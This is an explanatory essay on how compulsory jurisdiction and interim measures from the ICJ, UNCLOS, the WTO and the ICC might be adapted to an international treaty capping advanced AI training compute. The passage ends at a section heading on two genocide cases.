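# Compulsory dispute settlement and interim measures in international agreements on advanced AI

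## How an international tribunal gets power over a state

Under compulsory dispute settlement, states agree in advance that a court or tribunal may decide certain disputes between them, so one state can later bring a case without asking the other for fresh permission. Interim measures, also called provisional measures, are orders a tribunal makes to protect rights or prevent serious harm until it reaches its final decision. If governments ever conclude a treaty that limits or supervises the most capable AI systems (an advanced AI agreement), they will have to decide whether to include either of these. No court has yet ruled under such a treaty, so most of the evidence comes from older treaties.

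The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, is the most important court for the general law. It has fifteen judges, sits in The Hague and has heard cases between states since 1946. Unlike a national court, the ICJ needs the defendant's permission to try a case, as does every other international tribunal. According to the handbook published by the court's Registry, it is a fundamental principle that no sovereign state can become a party to a case unless it has consented in some manner (International Court of Justice, 2019).

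Every member of the United Nations is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs it, but this only gives the state access to the Court and does not count as consent to a case. A particular case needs a further agreement that covers the dispute or the class of disputes it belongs to. The Security Council cannot consent on a state's behalf. In the *Corfu Channel* case, between Britain and Albania, the Council had recommended that the two states go to the Court, and the judges did not treat the recommendation as a substitute for consent.

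### Signing, ratifying and entering into force

A state usually consents to a tribunal's power through a treaty, which becomes binding in steps under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The state first signs the treaty. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state. It confirms the text and, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, shows that the state is willing to continue the process. By later ratifying the treaty, the state tells the others that it consents to be legally bound. The treaty binds the states that have consented from the date it enters into force. Most treaties set that date themselves. If a treaty has no rule for this, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented.

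The wait between signature and entry into force can be long. The Vienna Convention itself was signed on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in an online treaty database.

Until the treaty binds it, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. If a government signed an AI treaty and kept building the systems the treaty forbids, other states might accuse it of bad faith, but they could not bring a case under the treaty's dispute article, which would not bind that government yet. States that want a treaty to take effect sooner can agree under the Vienna Convention to apply all or part of it provisionally before it enters into force, though any of them can normally stop by giving notice that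 it does not intend to join.

### Four ways to consent

The simplest way to accept a tribunal's jurisdiction is a special agreement for one case. Two states that already have a dispute conclude a short treaty that defines the scope of the dispute and refers it to a particular court or tribunal (ELAC, 2023). Both sides want an answer, so they rarely fight about jurisdiction. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, by Switzerland and six other governments, puts the number of such cases at 17, about 15 percent of the ICJ's total, and most of them concerned borders or islands (Swiss FDFA, 2014). This seems unlikely to work for AI, because a government accused of an unlawful training run would have to agree, after the accusation, to let judges examine it.

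A compromissory clause is a treaty article that sends disputes about the treaty to a named court or tribunal, usually after negotiation has failed. By ratifying the treaty, a state consents to this before any dispute arises, unless the treaty lets it opt out. Any other party can then file a case against it without its further agreement. The International Court of Justice estimates that around 400 treaties in force give it jurisdiction in this way, on subjects from narcotics to genocide. Treaties are the basis for about 40 percent of the Court's cases, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs.

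These clauses can cover disputes that the governments signing them did not have in mind. In 1955 the United States and Iran concluded a Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations and Consular Rights, which contained a compromissory clause. The US Navy attacked and destroyed three Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and Iran sued under the treaty in 1992. In December 1996 the International Court of Justice (1996) rejected a US objection to its jurisdiction and let the case go ahead, though some judges dissented. Foreign ministry legal advisers who read a draft AI treaty will have cases like this in mind, because a clause about "application of the treaty" could bring a dispute over a military data centre before judges.

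The optional clause, Article 36(2) of the ICJ Statute, is broader still. It lets a state declare at any time that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in all legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. These states' relationship to the Court is a little like that of citizens to their national courts. The Court counted 73 declarations among the Statute's 193 parties in December 2018, compared with 35 among 61 in 1950. Fifteen more states had made declarations and later withdrawn them, nine of them after being sued. Those nine withdrawals are probably the most important of these figures, because advance consent matters most to other states when the state that gave it no longer wants to be bound. If a government can withdraw its declaration on short notice, the other states are protected only against a sudden withdrawal.

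Finally, a state can consent after another state has filed a case against it, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. The applicant files without any basis for jurisdiction and invites the respondent to accept it. Until the respondent agrees, by an express statement or by conduct such as pleading its case, the Court can only pass the application on. Applicants have relied on the doctrine in about a tenth of ICJ cases, according to the Swiss FDFA, but only France has accepted such an invitation, in two cases.

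### Reservations

States can also limit what they accept by making a reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for the state making it. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. A reservation also changes the provision to the same extent for the other party in its dealings with the reserving state. If a treaty is among a small number of states, and each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole text, a reservation needs acceptance by every party. An AI treaty among a handful of leading powers might well fall under this stricter rule, though its drafters would be wiser to include an explicit article on reservations than to leave the point open to dispute.

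Some treaties let a state opt out of compulsory dispute settlement. The model clause for multilateral treaties in the Swiss FDFA handbook lets each party declare, on joining, that the dispute article does not bind it. An optional exception is narrower. It lets a state exclude by declaration a category of dispute specified in the treaty, while compulsory settlement still applies to other disputes.

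States attach similar limits to their optional clause declarations. Of the 73 declarations in force in 2018, 55 carried conditions. Some excluded disputes about armed forces or territory, and 28 excluded matters within the state's domestic jurisdiction. A few went further and reserved the state's right to decide for itself which matters those were, which comes close to letting the state being sued decide whether the Court can hear the case. Ten states originally reserved this right, and five still did in 2018. A newer and milder example is Iceland's declaration of 26 February 2026, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank. Iceland accepts the Court's jurisdiction, but for disputes about the law of the sea it keeps the limits and exceptions that apply under the UN convention on that subject.

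Such exclusions are reciprocal, so if one state excludes disputes about its armed forces, any state it sues can invoke the same exclusion against it. Under a rule like this, a government that kept its military AI outside a tribunal's jurisdiction would also lose the power to bring a case there about a rival's military AI.

### From application to remedy

A state that brings a case alone starts it by filing an application that names the respondent, the subject of the dispute and the basis for jurisdiction. Either side may ask for interim measures at any time after that. The request takes priority over all other business, and the International Court of Justice generally decides it within three to four weeks.

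Next the respondent may raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the tribunal has no jurisdiction or should not hear the claim. At the ICJ, these suspend work on the merits, the question of whether the respondent broke the law. Respondents raised them in 47 cases between 1946 and 2018 and succeeded in about two-thirds; unsuccessful objections still delayed the final decision by more than a year. If the case goes ahead, the parties argue the merits first in writing and then at hearings. The Court may also decide on remedies, such as compensation, sometimes in a separate phase. Its judgment is binding and cannot be appealed, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council. The case continues even if the respondent refuses to take part, but the judges must then satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound.

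Interim measures exist because a case takes an average of four years from application to final judgment. In 1999 Germany sued the United States because the authorities had not told Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom Arizona was about to execute, of his right to help from a German consulate. A final judgment would come too late to help him. Within 24 hours, the Court ordered the United States to do what it could to prevent the execution until the case was over. Arizona executed him anyway. The case continued, and in its June 2001 judgment the Court held for the first time that its interim orders are legally binding.

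Binding orders this early in a case are hard to reconcile with the principle of consent. Beamguard points out in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* that states agree to obey a final judgment, reached after full evidence and a full hearing, whereas an interim order follows a limited review and a hearing of about a day. The tribunal also needs only a provisional finding that it has jurisdiction to issue one. The objection has force, and a state with much to lose from a mistaken order will raise it. But a tribunal that had to settle every doubt about its jurisdiction first could not have acted in time to help LaGrand.

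### Companies, investors and advisory opinions

Only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ. An AI company that objected to an inspection or a shutdown could not appear there; its government would have to take up the complaint as its own. Companies do bring claims against foreign governments elsewhere, in arbitrations under investment treaties. The International Court of Justice handbook puts these at about two-thirds of the arbitrations at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate institution in The Hague that administers tribunals set up for single cases. But investors typically want money for a damaged business, so how governments behave in those cases is weak evidence of whether a state would halt a strategic programme if a tribunal ordered it to at a rival's request.

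The UN General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN bodies can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question. There is no respondent, and the opinion binds nobody. The General Assembly could ask today what international law already requires of states that develop dangerous AI. The opinion might influence governments, but the Court could not use it to order anyone to stop a training run.

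### What a dispute about AI might look like

Proposals for AI treaties cover the rules in more detail than the tribunals that would apply them. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, found that most proposals for new international AI institutions leave out any detailed analysis of treaty design. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate AI models above a training compute threshold, a set number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The suggested thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. For models above the threshold, a state might have to submit the models and laboratories to audits, keep development inside a joint international laboratory, or stop it altogether. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a network of national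 AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. A treaty could also require states to admit inspectors to data centres and report serious incidents.

Suppose such a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, and one state concludes from chip purchases and electricity use that a data centre in another state has exceeded the cap. The second state replies that its main training run stopped below the cap and that the rest of the computing went into refining the finished model, which the cap does not cover. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers already disagree on this point. A tribunal would have to decide what the treaty counts and then how much computing took place, probably from evidence that the second state holds and regards as secret. If the run continues and finishes in a few months while the case takes four years, the judgment will concern a model that has long been in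 use. The complaining state would therefore ask for an interim order to halt the run or let inspectors in. But if the accused state turned out to be right, a halt would have set it back months against its competitors without justification.

There are three main answers to who should handle a dispute like that.

One option is to make the tribunal's jurisdiction automatic, so that a state ratifying the AI agreement also accepts the tribunal and its power to make interim orders. Supporters argue that a state's promise means little if, when accused of breaking it, the state can refuse to let a judge decide the case.

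Another option is to keep the tribunal but require each state's separate consent to its jurisdiction, or let states exclude subjects such as military and intelligence work. The case for this is that powerful states may join a treaty that limits the tribunal's jurisdiction when they would stay out of one that gives it full jurisdiction.

The last option replaces the court with a council of governments, advised by technical inspectors. Its supporters think that suspected breaches call for engineering knowledge and political bargaining more than legal judgment, and that a great power would be more likely to settle with its peers than to obey judges.

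## The case for jurisdiction that follows from ratification alone

Governments that agree on a treaty text often disagree later about what it means. In the data centre dispute above, the two states disagree about which computing counts towards the cap, and neither reading is absurd. If no judge has authority over both states, each will apply its own reading to itself, and the cap will not restrain a state that can argue for a reading that suits it.

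Supporters of automatic jurisdiction argue that a state should accept the tribunal's jurisdiction in the same act by which it accepts the rules. A government that ratifies the cap but declines jurisdiction keeps the right to decide whether it has complied, and it asks every other party to trust it in a way that it probably would not trust a rival. Supporters can concede that judges make mistakes, because even a mistaken ruling would leave the two states working to the same cap, which they were not doing before.

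Larsson, Sweden's delegate to the conference that wrote the modern law of the sea, made this case on 6 April 1976. According to the United Nations' *61st Plenary meeting* (1976), a summary record of the debate, he thought that a state should not be the sole interpreter of the rules, because one-sided readings could destroy carefully negotiated compromises. He added that binding settlement would protect states from political and economic pressure by others. He also saw no conflict with sovereignty, because Sweden had already accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction without becoming less sovereign.

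### What a state accepts when it joins UNCLOS

The conference produced the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the best working model of this position. The treaty covers most uses of the ocean and has 171 parties, all of them states except the European Union. Petrig (2026) explains in *Law of the Sea Arbitration* that a state that joins consents in advance to arbitration or adjudication under Part XV, so a claimant needs no further consent once a dispute arises. Article 297 excludes some subjects, and Article 298 lets a state exclude others. Five articles contain most of the rules for disputes on the remaining subjects.

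Article 286 of UNCLOS lets one state start a case alone. If the parties have not settled a dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application by other means, it goes to a court or tribunal "at the request of any party to the dispute". The claimant must first exchange views with the other side under Article 283, but the respondent cannot use this requirement to delay the case indefinitely. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg that UNCLOS created, held in 1999 that a state may stop negotiating once it concludes that the possibilities of settlement are exhausted.

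**Article 287** settles where the case goes. A state may choose one or more of four forums by written declaration when it signs or joins, or at any later time:

- ITLOS;
- the ICJ;
- an Annex VII tribunal, which has five arbitrators appointed for the one case;
- an Annex VIII tribunal, which hears disputes about fishing, pollution, marine research and navigation, and whose members are specialists in those fields.

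Under UNCLOS, if both sides have accepted the same forum, the case goes there. A state that has declared nothing counts as having accepted Annex VII arbitration, and if the two sides have accepted different forums, the case also goes to Annex VII arbitration. In either situation the parties can still agree on something else. A state can revoke its declaration, but the declaration stays in force for three months after notice, and pending cases continue. Revoking it also gains the state very little, because the state falls back to arbitration, whereas withdrawing an optional clause declaration at the ICJ takes a state out of that system of jurisdiction.

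States have used only ITLOS and Annex VII arbitration, which is the default forum. No state has set up an Annex VIII tribunal, and although the ICJ has heard many maritime cases, its jurisdiction in them never rested on UNCLOS. By Petrig's count, claimants started more than 20 cases under Annex VII between 1994 and mid-2025, and 15 of these went ahead as Annex VII arbitrations.

Under Article 288(4), the tribunal makes the final decision on its own jurisdiction. Without such a rule, a respondent could end any case by denying that the tribunal had power to hear it, so jurisdiction would not be automatic in practice. The ICJ has the same power under its Statute. The rule cannot make a state attend, and Russia stayed away from the *Arctic Sunrise* case, which concerned a Greenpeace ship it had seized. But a state's denial or absence does not determine whether the tribunal has jurisdiction.

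Article 288(2) also lets states apply UNCLOS's dispute settlement system, Part XV, to related treaties. They did this in the 1995 agreement on migratory fish stocks, which applies Part XV to all its parties, whether or not they have joined UNCLOS. The United States, which has never ratified UNCLOS, ratified that agreement in 1996.

Under Article 290, a court or tribunal that considers it has prima facie jurisdiction may order any interim measures it finds appropriate to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. It may do so only if one of the parties asks, and only after giving both a chance to be heard. Paragraph 6 requires the parties to comply promptly.

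UNCLOS uses stronger wording than the ICJ Statute. The Statute lets the ICJ "indicate" measures, and until *LaGrand* it was unclear whether these were binding. Under UNCLOS a tribunal "prescribes" measures, and Mensah, then a judge at ITLOS, writes in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* that there was never any doubt that these were binding. Mensah also concludes that a tribunal can act to protect the environment even if the requesting state cannot show that any of its own rights are at risk, and that it can order measures different from those the state requested.

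Arbitration creates a practical problem because a tribunal for a single case takes weeks or months to form. The United Nations' *60th Plenary meeting* (1976) records that Riphagen, the Dutch delegate, raised this problem and proposed that a permanent court act in the meantime, subject to review by the arbitrators. Article 290(5) does almost exactly that. Once the claimant asks for interim measures, the parties have two weeks to agree on a court to hear the request. If they fail, ITLOS may hear it. To grant the measures, ITLOS must consider that the future arbitral tribunal would have prima facie jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for that tribunal.

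ITLOS has the unusual power to give orders in a case that another body will decide, to states that, as Mensah puts it, have not accepted its jurisdiction over the dispute. Their consent comes from the treaty alone. The paragraph of UNCLOS that grants this power is probably the most useful one for the argument about ratification, because it shows how far consent in advance can stretch. A state can ratify, never mention ITLOS in any declaration, and still be bound by an ITLOS order a few weeks after a rival complains.

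The urgency condition limits the power. In November 2001 Ireland asked ITLOS to stop the United Kingdom from commissioning a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. The tribunal ruled on 3 December, less than four weeks later. It did not find the situation urgent enough to require the suspension in the short period before the arbitrators took over, and instead ordered the two governments to exchange information and co-operate.

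Article 309 of UNCLOS forbids reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them. A state may make declarations when it joins, but under Article 310 these cannot change the treaty's legal effect for that state. A state therefore cannot use a reservation to exclude Part XV when it ratifies. Without Article 309, states could have disputed whether such a reservation was allowed, because the Vienna Convention's general test is whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

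### Three states under the default rule

Suppose an advanced AI agreement copied these articles but replaced ITLOS with a new standing AI tribunal. State A has chosen the tribunal and State B the ICJ. State C ratified the agreement but never filed a declaration, perhaps because its ministries could not agree on one.

The negotiators of UNCLOS considered other default rules that would have produced different results. In April 1976, Riphagen suggested treating a silent state as having accepted the other party's choice, which would have sent A's dispute with C to the standing tribunal. The United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text (part IV)* (1976), a draft from November of that year, made arbitration the default for silent states, but when the parties' choices differed, it let the claimant choose between arbitration and a forum the respondent had accepted. The table applies that draft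 and the final rule to the three states.

| Claimant and respondent | Rule in the November 1976 draft | Final rule in Article 287 |
|---|---|---|
| A sues B | ICJ or arbitration, as A prefers | Arbitration |
| B sues A | Standing tribunal or arbitration, as B prefers | Arbitration |
| A or B sues C | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| C sues A | Standing tribunal or arbitration, as C prefers | Arbitration |
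| C sues B | ICJ or arbitration, as C prefers | Arbitration |

The final rule is cruder but probably better for an AI agreement. Under the draft, C would have gained an advantage by staying silent, since it could have sued A or B in a court but been sued only in arbitration. Under Article 287, every pair of states has the same forum whichever side sues, so a state gains nothing by staying silent and the parties have little to argue about at the start of an urgent case.

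Suppose A believes that B is conducting a training run above the cap. On day 0, A sends B a written notification that starts the arbitration, names A's arbitrator, and requests an order to halt the run. A and B then have two weeks to agree on a court to hear that request. They do not agree, so on day 14 A takes the request to the standing AI tribunal, which B has never chosen. If the requirements of prima facie jurisdiction and urgency are met, the tribunal can issue a binding order to B.

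The arbitral tribunal forms in the meantime. Under Annex VII, B has 30 days from the notification to name an arbitrator, and the two sides have 60 days to agree on the other three. If either step fails, a party has two weeks to ask the president of the standing tribunal to fill the empty seats, and the president must do so within a further 30 days. Even if B refuses all co-operation, there should be five arbitrators by about day 104. They can then confirm, change or revoke the interim order.

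Mensah reads Article 290(5) to mean that an ITLOS order lasts only until the arbitral tribunal exists. But in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case, which Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan over an experimental fishing programme, the ITLOS order of August 1999 stayed in force until the arbitrators revoked it a year later. An AI agreement should state explicitly that such an order remains in force after the tribunal is formed, because a halted training run could otherwise lawfully restart before the arbitrators had considered the case.

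### Why states accepted it as part of a package

The drafters of UNCLOS had already seen optional dispute settlement fail. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted four treaties on the law of the sea and put compulsory settlement into an optional protocol. Only 37 states joined the protocol, and Petrig notes that no state ever used it.

When negotiations on a new treaty began in 1973, governments wanted a single text that states would ratify whole and that nearly every state would join. That required trades between governments with very different interests. Coastal states wanted control over resources far from shore, while naval and trading powers wanted free passage through the same waters. Negotiators sometimes reached agreement only by choosing words that each side could read in its own way, and they were also regulating things that no treaty had regulated before, such as deep seabed mining.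 A state that made a concession therefore had to worry that its counterpart would later interpret away what it had promised in return. Compulsory settlement protected against that risk, and Petrig quotes a description of it as "the cement which should hold the whole structure together".

Several delegates made almost this argument on 6 April 1976. Varvesi of Italy wanted the dispute rules in the same document as the substantive rules, so that no state could accept one set without the other. Jacovides of Cyprus spoke more openly about his country's interests, saying that Cyprus was small and militarily weak and that countries like it would lose most if powerful states could interpret the treaty for themselves. Learson of the United States called a comprehensive system of third-party settlement indispensable and wanted it to cover all parties and all parts of the treaty, with a few tightly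 drawn exceptions. Cyprus and the United States backed the same system, which suggests that it served more than just weak states.

China's delegate, Lai Ya-li, objected that unconditional compulsory jurisdiction would place a judicial organ above the sovereign state, and wanted any such procedures in a separate protocol. Romania also wanted an optional protocol, with arbitration only if each state consented in each case, and predicted that more states would then support the treaty. Turkey's delegate, Guney, noted that only a third of the states party to the ICJ's Statute had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and argued that it was pointless to design a system for governments more willing to accept it than existing ones were.

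The legal answer to the sovereignty objection is that a state uses its sovereignty to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction when it ratifies, and a party to UNCLOS can withdraw on a year's notice.

The record mostly goes against Romania's prediction, since the optional protocol of 1958 drew 37 parties and the compulsory system has 171.

Many of the doubters accepted compulsory jurisdiction because they could choose the forum. Some governments favoured the ICJ. Many developing states distrusted it and wanted a new court, while the Soviet bloc opposed all courts but would accept arbitration. On 3 August 1976 the conference's president, Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, described the principles he thought delegates widely shared. According to the notes in *Dispute Settlement First Informal Plenary Meeting* (1976), they included a binding final judgment at some stage and free choice among the available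 methods. Governments could therefore disagree about which forum to trust, provided that each of them was left with one.

The figures need some caution because states joined UNCLOS for many reasons. The treaty gave every coastal state rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shores, a large benefit that came only with compulsory settlement. China ratified the whole treaty in 1996, although it had wanted dispute settlement in a separate protocol. The United States, which had called the settlement system indispensable, stayed out, mainly because of the treaty's rules on seabed mining. An AI agreement that consisted only of prohibitions would offer states much less in return for accepting compulsory settlement. Negotiators would need to add something valuable, such as access to advanced chips or to the results of joint safety research, and make it available only to states that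 accept the whole text.

### Automatic panels at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reached compulsory jurisdiction by changing a voting rule. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments decided by consensus. An accused state could therefore delay the creation of a panel, the small group of experts who would hear the case, and could block the adoption of a report that went against it.

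Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have needed consensus to reject a panel rather than to create one. A complaining state first asks for consultations. If these fail within 60 days, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to create a panel. The accused state can prevent this at the first meeting, but at the second the body must create the panel unless every member present, including the complaining state, agrees not to. The same rule applies to adopting reports. Every member accepts this system by joining. The plainest form of the self-judging problem is a state deciding for itself that another has broken the rules, and members also promise not to do this.

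Unlike a tribunal under UNCLOS, a WTO panel cannot order interim measures, so a member can keep an unlawful tariff in place until the case is over and usually owes nothing for the damage done in the meantime. Compulsory jurisdiction does not automatically include interim powers, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to grant them separately.

The WTO's later history also shows that a state can undermine compulsory jurisdiction by blocking the appointment of judges. Members appoint the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, so a single member can prevent an appointment. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Jurisdiction is still compulsory on paper, but a losing state can now keep a panel's report from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot sit. Annex VII of UNCLOS is better protected,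 because the president of ITLOS must consult the parties but can appoint arbitrators without their agreement.

### The International Criminal Court and private developers

Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has the most direct wording of the three. A state that becomes a party "thereby accepts the jurisdiction of the Court" over the crimes the Statute covers, which were originally genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, with aggression to be added later under narrower rules. The state does not choose a forum or file a declaration, and Article 120 forbids reservations. Article 124 allowed one temporary exception, under which a new party could exclude for seven years war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France and Colombia used this exception.

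Unlike the other two systems, the ICC tries individuals. When a state party or the prosecutor starts a case, the Court can normally act if the crime took place on a party's territory or the accused is a national of a party. A citizen of a state that never joined can therefore face trial for a crime committed on a party's territory, which is one reason the United States has opposed the Court.

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce argues that people designing an AI treaty should study the ICC, which he regards as the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on private persons. Most enforcement proposals borrow from arms control, where the weapons usually belong to governments. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a cap on computing would have to restrain corporations and researchers as well as states. He worries in particular about a company that does forbidden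 work in a lax jurisdiction and then profits from it in a strict one. No single national regulator can watch everything such a company does abroad.

He thinks two features of the ICC seem worth copying. One is complementarity, the principle that the Court steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. In an AI treaty, a national regulator would deal with its own companies first. The other is states' detailed duties to co-operate with the Court, which would matter if a company's data centres, staff and headquarters were in different countries.

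Pearce acknowledges that the ICC tries individuals, while the offender under an AI treaty would usually be a company. He also concedes that training too large a model is hardly comparable to genocide, and he thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He claims only that the ICC's principles and political history deserve attention.

The rule in Article 12 on territory and nationality would close much of the loophole he describes. An AI treaty that used it would cover companies from member states wherever they trained, and foreign companies that trained inside a member state. Only companies from non-member states training outside the treaty's territory would be beyond reach. But a criminal trial comes after the event, and nothing in Article 12 would let a court order a government to halt a training run in progress. A treaty would need something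 like Article 290 to do that.

UNCLOS also offers a model for private companies that Pearce does not discuss. Tomka and Hernández point out in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* that private parties can appear before a special chamber of ITLOS in disputes about mining the international seabed. A state's choice of forum under Article 287 does not affect its duty to accept that chamber. Each mining company must have a sponsoring state, which must take reasonable steps to make the company obey the rules. Governments that balk at criminal charges against engineers might accept a similar arrangement, in which a state answers for the developers it licenses and the developers can defend themselves in the same proceedings.

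### What an AI agreement would have to contain

Ratification alone can give a tribunal all the consent it legally needs. Tomka and Hernández, writing about UNCLOS, note that if the parties have made no special agreement, the Convention itself can provide the legal basis for a case brought by one state. An AI agreement would need an equally clear sentence stating that each party, by ratifying, accepts the tribunal's jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement and its power to order interim measures. The agreement would follow the articles above in providing for a default forum, a tribunal that rules on its own jurisdiction, a standing body for urgent requests and a ban on reservations. Several less obvious gaps could still prevent ratification alone from being enough.

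Computing thresholds will quickly become outdated, so the parties may put them in a technical annex that a committee updates. A state accused of exceeding a new threshold could then argue that it had consented to judges interpreting the treaty but not the committee's decisions. The jurisdiction clause should therefore name both.

Side agreements are a greater danger. Under Article 281 of UNCLOS, Part XV does not apply if the parties to a dispute have agreed on another way to settle it and that agreement excludes any further procedure. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had a separate treaty on bluefin tuna, under which a dispute went to judges or arbitrators only if all sides consented. In August 2000 a majority of the arbitrators held that this was enough to exclude Part XV, though the tuna treaty did not mention it, which ended the case. In 2015 the tribunal in the *South China Sea* case,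 between the Philippines and China, disagreed and required a clear exclusion. Leading AI powers may well sign bilateral deals on inspections or chips beside any wider treaty. The wider treaty should therefore provide that another agreement displaces its tribunal only if the parties to that agreement expressly state this in it.

A state that expects to lose a case may try to withdraw from the treaty. A party to UNCLOS must give a year's notice and remains responsible for what happened while it was a party. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which is less time than it could take to form an Annex VII tribunal against an unwilling respondent. If an AI agreement copied that period, it would have to state that the tribunal keeps jurisdiction over everything a state did before its withdrawal took effect, including in cases that other parties file afterwards.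 It would also have to state that interim orders already in force continue to bind that state.

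## The case for separate or limited consent

UNCLOS, the best model of automatic jurisdiction, lets states exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement by making a declaration under Article 298. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have all done so. When a US Senate committee recommended joining the treaty in 2004 and again in 2007, its draft terms contained the same exclusion. Supporters of limited consent suspect that several of the most powerful parties would not have joined without this option.

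Their argument starts from how a government decides whether to join. Suppose ministers want an AI agreement because it would restrain their rivals as well as themselves. Their legal advisers warn that, in the worst case, foreign judges could order the country to halt a military programme after a complaint from the rival that the programme is meant to deter. This may be unlikely, but no defence ministry will ignore it, and it could keep the state out. If ministers can exclude military disputes, the state joins and accepts everything else, including the cap, reporting of its large training runs and inspections of its commercial data centres. The other members gain all of this and give up only the ability to bring lawsuits that the state would never have agreed to face.

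Limited consent may also keep a state in a treaty after it loses a case. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations provides for ICJ jurisdiction in a separate optional protocol, under which *LaGrand* was brought. In 2004 the United States lost again, in a case Mexico brought on behalf of about fifty of its nationals on death row. In March 2005 the United States withdrew from the protocol but stayed in the convention, so American police must still tell arrested foreigners that they can ask for consular help. If the jurisdiction clause had been in the convention itself, the United States would have had to choose between facing more such cases and giving up rules that protect Americans arrested abroad. It might well have stayed and faced the cases, so a supporter of automatic jurisdiction could cite the same episode to argue that the protocol made it too easy to leave the court's jurisdiction.

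### How a state keeps a dispute out of court

An optional clause declaration is the easiest device to tailor, because the state writes the whole text. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom at the ICJ for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. The judges split eight to eight in October 2016, and the president's casting vote ended the case. Early in 2017 Britain amended its declaration, which now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and are parties to the case. A government with a leading AI programme could copy this exclusion almost word for word to cover disputes about AI.

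A state can achieve a similar result within a single treaty by making a reservation to the compromissory clause. It then accepts the treaty's rules but not the article that sends disputes to the court. Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention sends disputes to the ICJ at the request of either side. Rwanda joined with a one-sentence reservation that it did not consider itself bound by that article, while the US reservation requires specific US consent in each case. *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (Bhandari, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. Such reservations also limit the state that makes them. In June 2023 the ICJ refused to let the United States intervene at the preliminary objections stage of Ukraine's case against Russia under the Convention, because the United States had excluded Article IX.

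With an opt-in protocol, a state that does nothing stays outside the court's jurisdiction. About 180 states are parties to the consular convention, but only about 50 are parties to its protocol. Many of the rest probably never considered the protocol and decided against it. If a treaty instead lists optional exceptions, as Article 298 of UNCLOS does, the court clause binds a state that does nothing.

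A security exception in a treaty's substantive rules is more drastic because it changes the duty as well as who can judge it. A state that commits genocide breaks the Genocide Convention whether or not any court can hear the case. But a state whose trade restriction falls within the security exception of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) does not breach the agreement. If an AI treaty only excluded disputes over military training runs from a court's jurisdiction, inspectors and other governments could still call an excessive run unlawful, but they could not if the treaty's rules exempted that run.

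### Article 298 and the meaning of "military"

Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state exclude, by declaration, disputes about sea boundaries and historic bays, military activities and some kinds of law enforcement at sea, and matters that the UN Security Council is handling. A state can make its declaration at any time. China made one in 2006, ten years after it ratified the convention. A new declaration does not affect a case already under way. The exclusions are reciprocal, so a state that excludes a category of dispute cannot bring such a dispute against another party without that party's consent.

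UNCLOS does not define "military activities", so tribunals have had to. In the *South China Sea* case, the Philippines complained about the artificial island that China had built at Mischief Reef. Chinese officials had repeatedly described the work as civilian. In 2016 the arbitrators accepted that description and kept jurisdiction, although the island had obvious military value. They declined to rule on a confrontation at Second Thomas Shoal because it was plainly military. Chinese ships had tried to cut off Philippine marines stationed on a grounded warship there.

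The seizure of three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018 was harder to classify. Russian forces had fired on the ships and arrested 24 servicemen, and Russia, which had excluded military disputes, argued that no tribunal could hear the case. ITLOS provisionally treated the incident as closer to law enforcement and in May 2019 ordered Russia to release the ships and crews. In 2022 the arbitrators who took over the case held that part of the confrontation had been military and lay outside their jurisdiction, though they kept the claims about what happened after the arrests. (Russia had also relied on its Article 298 declaration to reject the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration.)

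Lawyers can disagree about whether shooting at a warship is a military activity, and they will certainly disagree about a data centre, because a single training run can produce a model that a company sells to hospitals and an army uses to plan operations. The approach in the Mischief Reef dispute would hold a government to its own earlier description of the site. This seems fair, but it would give governments a reason to call every large data centre military from the day it opens.

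### Two genocide cases that never reached the merits

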